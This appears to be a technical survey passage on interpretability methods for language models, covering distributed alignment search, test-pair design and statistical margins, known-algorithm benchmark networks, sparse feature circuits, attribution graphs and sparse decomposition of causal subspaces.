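Mueller and colleagues write that the choice of source inputs largely defines the task. For example, if the source replaces a name with a random one, the experiment is about how the model prefers the right name to a random one. This is a narrower question than how the model produces the right name.

Their multiple-choice data shows how much this choice matters. In one example, the base question asks for the colour of salmon meat, with the options A gray, B black, C white and D pink. The source is the same question with pink moved to third place, with the letters changed to E, Z, F and L, or with both changes. The table gives the answer the base should produce after each kind of copying. The last column gives the scores of DAS, as retrained by Muratore and Mathis at layer 17 of Gemma-2, on all pairs of each kind.

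| What differs in the source | Source's own answer | If the swap copies the position | If it copies the letter | If it copies nothing | DAS score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | C | C | C | D | 100.0 |
| Letters | L | D | L | D | 89.5 |
| Both | F | C | F | D | 85.6 |

In the first row, position and letter always change together, so DAS's perfect score there supports both hypotheses equally. When only the letters differ, the answer should stay the same, so 89.5% means the swap disturbed about one answer in ten. The average over the three rows is 91.7%, but the 85.6% in the last row is a better measure of whether this subspace holds the position, because all three predictions differ there.

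The wrong answers in the last row do not seem to come from copying the source's letter. On the 44 pairs used for a closer check, the model gave that letter 5.3% of the time after the DAS swap and 6.8% of the time with no swap. Copying the full vector produced the source's letter 13.6% of the time. It produced the correct letter 45.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the DAS swap.

None of the three rows tests whether the subspace also holds the colour. Pink is the correct answer to both questions every time, so copying "pink" along with the position would change nothing. To test this, the investigator would have to pair questions about different objects. Muratore and Mathis paired unrelated questions in their experiment on school science, but they kept the original option labels. If those labels are A to D in both questions, each position again has the same letter in both.

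Rival causal models are therefore useful only if they predict different outputs on the test pairs. An investigator can work out the predictions before any training, as in the table, and check whether any rival agrees with the main hypothesis in every row. Finding good rivals is harder because, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), there is no systematic method for choosing which algorithms to test.

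Requiring the network to answer both questions correctly also affects the design, because it mostly removes the harder pairs. Out of 50 pairs of each kind, Gemma-2 answers both questions correctly for all 50 when only the position changes, 35 when the letters are new, and 37 when both change.

Muratore and Mathis tested the swap on pairs outside the benchmark, with relabelled options. When the base had digits as labels, the swap worked on only 45–49% of pairs. Making no swap already scores about 32% there, so the swap achieves only 20–25% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

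Copying the entire vector between two questions with the labels 1 to 4 also worked on only 49.3% of pairs, even though position and label coincide there and copying either should have been enough. This failure is therefore probably not due to information elsewhere in the same vector. The missing information may reach later layers from other token positions. The original claim still holds for letters, but it doesn't describe how Gemma-2 represents answer positions in general.

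### How many pairs are enough?

A test set is a sample of the possible pairs, so its IIA would differ somewhat with another sample. If the true accuracy is *p* and the *n* pairs are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 91% on the benchmark's 122 usable multiple-choice pairs, this gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{122}} \approx 0.051,$$

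or about 5 points in each direction. The margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, so reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,150 pairs. That is easy for additions but much harder for the questions about colours.

The margin is wider for the pairs that matter most. DAS's 85.6% comes from 37 pairs, which gives a margin of about 11 points. These margins are probably too narrow, because the test set has only 50 questions, each in three altered versions. If a question is unusually easy for the method, all its versions may be easy, so 122 pairs contain less information than 122 unrelated ones would.

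Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on separate samples. With separate samples of 122 pairs and scores near 91%, the difference between the methods has a margin of error of about 7 points. If both methods were instead tested on the same 122 pairs and disagreed on only eight, with the first succeeding on six and the second on two, the first would lead by 3.3 points with a margin of error of about 4.5. That lead still isn't convincing, because two equally good methods would split eight disagreements at least this unevenly 29% of the time.

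This comparison requires the result for each pair, because the overall percentages don't show where the methods disagreed. Publishing those results would take almost no effort.

The spread across seeds shows how much a result depends on the random start of training. It doesn't capture the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs, because every seed is tested on the same ones. In one version of Muratore and Mathis' method, all three seeds scored 89.03%, so the standard deviation was 0.00, but the margin of error from testing on only 122 pairs was still about 5.5 points. Reducing that margin would have required more pairs, though several seeds are still needed to check whether training is reliable.

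### Networks with a known algorithm

None of these checks can show why the search for the carry failed, because nobody knows whether Gemma-2 or Llama computes one. In a network built to run a known algorithm that includes a carry, a failed search would clearly mean the method had missed it.

One way to get such a network is to compile it from a program. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, turns algorithms written in RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute, into working transformers. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the resulting networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no features overlap. A method could therefore do well on them without being able to separate overlapping features, which is what sparse autoencoders were designed to do.

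Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms using interchange intervention training. This method assigns each variable of the algorithm to a component of the network and rewards the network when swapping that component's value between inputs has the effect the algorithm predicts. By itself, the method allows components with no role in the algorithm to affect the output. For example, a network could implement $3x + 2$ by computing $a + b - c + 2$, where $a = 3x$ and both $b$ and $c$ equal $x$. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, replacing $a$ with its value from the source gives 14, as the algorithm predicts. But replacing $b$ in the same way changes the output from 5 to 8, although $b$ has no role in the algorithm.

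Their stricter version adds a penalty for this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{Loss}\left(y_b,\; \mathcal{N}_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\right),$$

where *V* is a component with no assigned variable and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base. The network now has to give its original answer when such a component is swapped. For their 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues continued training until every swap in the validation set had the right effect, or no effect where none was expected. The guarantee covers only inputs like those in training.

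Most of these networks took between one and eight hours to train on a single GPU. Mueller and colleagues later trained one for the sentences about two people. It has only six layers and 64 numbers in each hidden vector, but training it took 70 hours on a more powerful GPU. Somebody also has to write the algorithm, so the approach works only for tasks that people already know how to program.

Mueller and colleagues used their network to test methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between components by importance, and its score is the chance that a connection inside the true circuit ranks above one outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Exact activation patching, which overwrites each connection in turn and measures the effect, scored only 0.28. But on GPT-2 Small, where the true circuit is unknown, circuits from exact patching matched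 the model's behaviour on the same task more closely than those from any other method.

The two networks differ, so exact patching may really be better on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections one at a time even though their effects can combine. Still, checking against the known circuit exposed a weakness that a score based only on behaviour might have hidden.

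There is some evidence that results from these networks carry over to ordinary ones. For each of 11 randomly chosen tasks, Gupta and colleagues compared a Tracr network, one of their own networks and an ordinarily trained one. They used an automatic method to find unimportant components in each network, removed them and measured accuracy at different thresholds. Their own networks behaved more like the ordinarily trained ones than the Tracr networks did.

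But all three versions are small networks trained or built for one task. Gupta and colleagues left out tests of feature-finding methods such as SAEs because single-task networks have too few features to show superposition. The variables in the networks' algorithms are also assigned to whole attention heads and MLPs, so researchers can use the known answer to check whether DAS found the right component, but not whether it found the right subspace inside that component.

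A method that fails on such a network has a clear problem, since the task is simple and the answer is known. Success is weaker evidence, especially for DAS, because these networks were trained to give the right output after interchange interventions, which is the same criterion DAS uses to locate features. Ordinary language models are not trained this way.

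## What can be done when no correct causal model is known in advance?

Every causal test so far began with a hypothesis, even when Muratore and Mathis replaced the causal model with a semantic program. Researchers can't use DAS to look for a computation they haven't thought of. When a search fails, as it did for the carry, DAS gives them no guidance on what to try next.

The main argument for unsupervised features is that they can be found without a causal model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, object that supervised methods make researchers "begin with the answer", because the data must already isolate the behaviour being studied. SAE units are available before anyone has a hypothesis, so an investigator can examine the ones that matter in a task and get ideas from them.

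Each layer can have tens of thousands of units, which makes it hard to find the ones that matter. Readable descriptions are a poor guide. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) rated 90 SAEs from three language models on how interpretable their units were and how well the units steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.298. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An investigator therefore needs a causal score for each unit.

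### From units to a circuit

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M and used them to build circuits, which consist of units and the connections between them. Their main example is agreement between subject and verb. A pair of inputs might be "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the metric

$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is}).$$

A unit's indirect effect is the change in *m* when the network processes the first input but the unit takes its strength from the second. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every unit, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from the slope of *m*:

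$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\left(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\right),$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ and $a_{\text{patch}}$ are the unit's strengths on the two inputs. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit at once. It can be far off when the slope changes. If a unit's strength goes from 1 to 3 and *m* happens to be the square of the strength, the true effect is 8, but the slope at 1 is 2 and the estimate is 4. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two strengths gives 8.4. Marks and colleagues use this slower version because the simple one underestimated effects in the earliest layers.

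They keep the units and connections whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. The SAE's reconstruction errors also count as parts of the circuit. To check the result, they set everything outside the circuit *C* to its average value and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *M* is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the network without the circuit should score close to 0.

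On unseen sentences, fewer than 100 units and error terms accounted for most of the network's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But the error terms, which make up 1–15% of the variance in the hidden vectors, have no interpretation. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

The circuits did suggest a hypothesis about how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb must agree with "athlete". The hypothesis is that some units detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the relative clause, where the model reintroduces that information. The circuit behind this account has 86 parts, few enough for people to label, but its faithfulness is 0.21, which means it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

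A second experiment gives better evidence that interpreting units can lead to a correct prediction. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender always predicted the profession. A person then examined what the important units responded to and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy for the worst combination of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

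The person needed no examples that separated gender from profession, and didn't have to know beforehand that gender was the problem. But most people would suspect gender as a problem in such a classifier, so the experiment is better evidence that SAE units can replace labelled data than that they can reveal an unexpected concept.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace how a model produces its answer to one particular prompt. They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the MLPs compute. Its units read the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

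$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the strengths of the units in layer $\ell'$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitated output of the MLP in layer $\ell$.

In an 18-layer test model, the imitation predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the reconstruction errors back in and freeze the attention patterns and normalization at their original values. The outputs then match exactly, and the direct effect of one unit on another is a simple product:

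$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

A unit with strength 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 to a target unit contributes 3 to the target's total input, which is the sum of all such contributions. The resulting graph can have millions of connections. An automatic pruning step removes about 90% of the units and errors, but loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining units and group similar ones by hand.

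One graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36+59. Some units combine "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and promote a sum that ends in 5. Others estimate that the sum is about 92. Combining the two gives 95. Unlike the method taught in school, this account has no separate carry. Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar account of addition by studying neurons. If Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 also add this way, that would explain why the search for a carry failed.

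Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by reversing the sign of a group of units and measuring the effect on later units and on the answer. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the path for the last digit, left the estimate of size mostly intact, and made the model answer 98, which has the right last digit for 9+9. But reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, where the same reasoning would have predicted 92. The experiment supports the division into two paths but not every detail of how they work.

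These checks also have limits. A unit's strength is never negative on a real input, so reversing its sign puts the network into an artificial state, with the risks that Grant and colleagues describe. In one of their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers for each group that gave the intervention its largest effect.

A more basic gap is that the graph shows the information that moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts by changing where the model attends. The perturbation experiments can't test this, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed.

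Other groups can use the code released alongside Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) to make such graphs for open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations.

### Is a learned dictionary necessary?

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that Marks and colleagues used the wrong neurons when they compared 100 SAE units with 1,500 neurons. That comparison seemed to show that small circuits require a learned dictionary. Earlier work counted an MLP's numbers as neurons after its output matrix had compressed them, whereas Arora and colleagues used the numbers before compression. The MLP applies a non-linear function to each of these separately, which gives the individual numbers a special role that they lose once the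 matrix mixes them.

On the same agreement tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits made of these neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the compressed outputs. Arora and colleagues also changed the scoring method to RelP, which needs a single backward pass through a version of the network with its non-linear steps frozen. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the behaviour. SAE units did no better, and unlike them, neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error.

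Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, produced the capitals of other states. Across a set of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

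This case is a weaker example of discovery because the researchers knew what to look for. An earlier study with cross-layer transcoders had found the same six groups in another model. The researchers also selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose a steering strength for each group.

The result removes one reason for training a dictionary, since small circuits don't require it. Interpretability may still be a reason to train one. Raters in Marks and colleagues' study found SAE units significantly more interpretable than neurons, although those neurons were the compressed outputs of a much smaller model. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

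### What to do with a hypothesis that is partly right

A hypothesis suggested by features often gets a middling score when tested. An IIA of 70% might mean that the causal model is right for most inputs, or that it is wrong for all of them but often predicts the right output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) study this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using GPT-2 Small, which they trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10.

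They used DAS to test several causal models, each with one intermediate variable. With 2+3+4 as the base and 5+1+1 as the source, some of the models predict the following:

| Variable copied from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| First number | 5+3+4 = 12 |
| Sum of the first two numbers | 6+4 = 10 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 7 |

The last model had an IIA of 100% in every layer. It predicts only that the base run will give the source's answer, so a subspace passes if it carries everything the answer depends on. In early layers, the subspace could just hold the three numbers before any addition. The model is trivial because it doesn't specify how the network computes the sum.

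The informative models were less successful. Those whose variable was a single number worked up to layer 4, but by layer 11 only the trivial model worked. Between those layers, every informative model was partly right, and among the models whose variable was a sum of two numbers, the one that added the first two did best.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different inputs to different causal models. They define the strength of the combined hypothesis as

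$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

If the sum of the first two numbers explained 600 of the 1,000 possible inputs, the first number explained another 200, and the trivial model covered the rest, the strength would be 0.8. The investigator sets a minimum IIA. An algorithm then finds the largest set of inputs on which one of the causal models reaches that minimum, removes those inputs, and repeats the search on the rest. A higher minimum makes the hypothesis more accurate but leaves more inputs to the trivial model.

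Combining models improves this trade-off. On a second task, with true-or-false expressions, no single model in the reported examples covered more than about half of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the minimum IIA to 80%, each model covered all the inputs by itself, so combining them did not increase coverage.

However, the algorithm uses the results of the interventions to decide which inputs belong to which model, so it is bound to favour the combined hypothesis to some extent. It also gives no rule for assigning a new input to a model.

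### Finding where a hypothesis holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add such a rule. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate subspace for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Swap the subspace between pairs of inputs, in both directions, and look for a large group of inputs, or "bucket", in which at least 98% of the pairs pass.
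4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that bucket.

They tried it on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to compute $y = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$, which is true if $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true or if $o_3$ is. They began with a causal model whose only variable was the answer *y*. At one early position, DAS found a subspace for *y* with an IIA of about 78%. In the bucket where the swaps worked, $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was always false, so *y* equalled $o_3$. This suggests that the subspace holds only $o_3$.

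A calculation supports that reading. If the subspace held only $o_3$, a swap would fail when the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs differ in $o_1 \wedge o_2$. When each variable is true half the time, this happens in 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 19% of random pairs, so the IIA would be 81%, close to the observed score.

Li and colleagues then made $o_1 \wedge o_2$ a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated $o_1$ as well. Starting from only the answer, they had recovered all the steps of the algorithm. The result is also evidence against $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$, which always gives the same answers but uses different intermediate steps.

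The procedure also worked on a language model that nobody had trained for the task. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked about one of them. They hypothesised that the model finds the answer through the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs passed in both directions. The successful bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one. A classifier that used only position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, while one that used SAE units selected inputs with an IIA of 98%. Other researchers had already found by hand that the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, so this experiment confirms that the procedure can recover a known failure.

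The results for city facts are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. About 10% of the pairs passed. The successful buckets had an IIA of about 98% and contained mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities. But pairs of cities that share a language would also pass without a swap, so the high score shows only that the swap rarely disrupts the correct answer within a bucket. An investigator should check that the variable takes different values within a bucket before concluding that the hypothesis holds there.

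The procedure also needs a starting hypothesis, and Li and colleagues tested it mainly on hypotheses with a single variable.

### Translating a subspace into SAE units

DAS doesn't describe the directions in the subspaces it finds. If a few SAE units had the same effect as a subspace, their descriptions might help to explain what it contains. *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces*, presented at ICML 2026, tests this with causal sparse distillation (CSD). CSD looks for a small set of units in an existing SAE that reproduces the results of swapping the DAS subspace. The score is the share of the subspace's effect that these units reproduce.

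Suppose DAS has found the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the SAE has a unit along that direction, swapping that unit alone can be enough. If it has units only along (1, 0) and (0, 1), both must be swapped, which replaces the vector's entire component in that plane and may transfer other information.

In 16 settings with artificial data, where the correct units were known, CSD found those units even when other units were correlated with them. It missed none and chose no wrong ones, giving it an F1 score of 1.00. Binary masks and a method based on average differences failed.

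Results on real models from the Gemma and Qwen families were mixed. In some multiple-choice cases, it mattered which units CSD chose. For city facts, random sets of the same size could do about as well, so a high score there is weak evidence of which units hold the attribute. At one place in a 27-billion-parameter model, DAS found a valid subspace but a small set of SAE units could not reproduce its effect, so the SAE's dictionary failed to express a known variable compactly.

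A companion paper, *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, predicts the outcome of CSD from two measurements made before it runs: how closely the best-matching SAE directions line up with the DAS subspace, and roughly how many independent directions the SAE's decoder spans. Together they predicted the scores of left-out cases with an $R^2$ of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Model size alone gave an $R^2$ of −2.00, meaning its squared errors were three times those of always guessing the average.

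Some of these failures may be hard to avoid. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues suggest that part of each hidden vector matters to the model but doesn't divide into a few active units. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows in a simplified model that the training objective can reward merging or splitting features.

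An investigator can therefore use CSD to determine whether a mask failed because the dictionary lacks suitable units. CSD doesn't reduce the supervision required, because the DAS subspace has to be found first.

### Discovery followed by a causal test

Starting with features saves effort mainly in the search. Marks and colleagues' simpler estimate scores every unit in the network with three passes per pair of inputs, while a full DAS search can take more than a hundred training runs. The scores also narrow down the layers and token positions, so the investigator can run DAS in only a few places. Both Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues can also score units on single inputs instead of pairs, by comparing each unit's strength with zero. Marks and colleagues did this for thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found.

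People still have to read, name and group the units, and a name can be wrong even if the causal effect is real. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a DAS subspace that seemed to encode whether a sum is true, and intervening on it could turn the model's wrong judgements into right ones. On new examples, a probe on this subspace predicted the model's own verdict perfectly but predicted whether the sum was true only at chance.

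If the features come from an SAE, training it again with other seeds takes more compute. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used 15 dictionaries to steer a model of astronomical images. All of them beat a random direction, which scored 13.4%, but only two beat a simple difference between class averages. Three dictionaries that differed only in their seed scored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, so an investigator who had trained only the third would have had a much weaker lead.

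The confirming test takes as much work as any other. For addition, the attribution graph suggests replacing the carry in the causal model with the last digit of the sum. An investigator could test this on Gemma-2 with 36+59 as the base and 21+42 as the source.

| What the swap copies | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Last digit of the sum | 93 |
| Carry | 85 |
| Everything | 63 |
| Nothing | 95 |

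The new hypothesis predicts something that none of the others do, so the pair is a good test. But the investigator now has to specify a causal model, build a counterfactual dataset, and run a DAS search with the usual controls.
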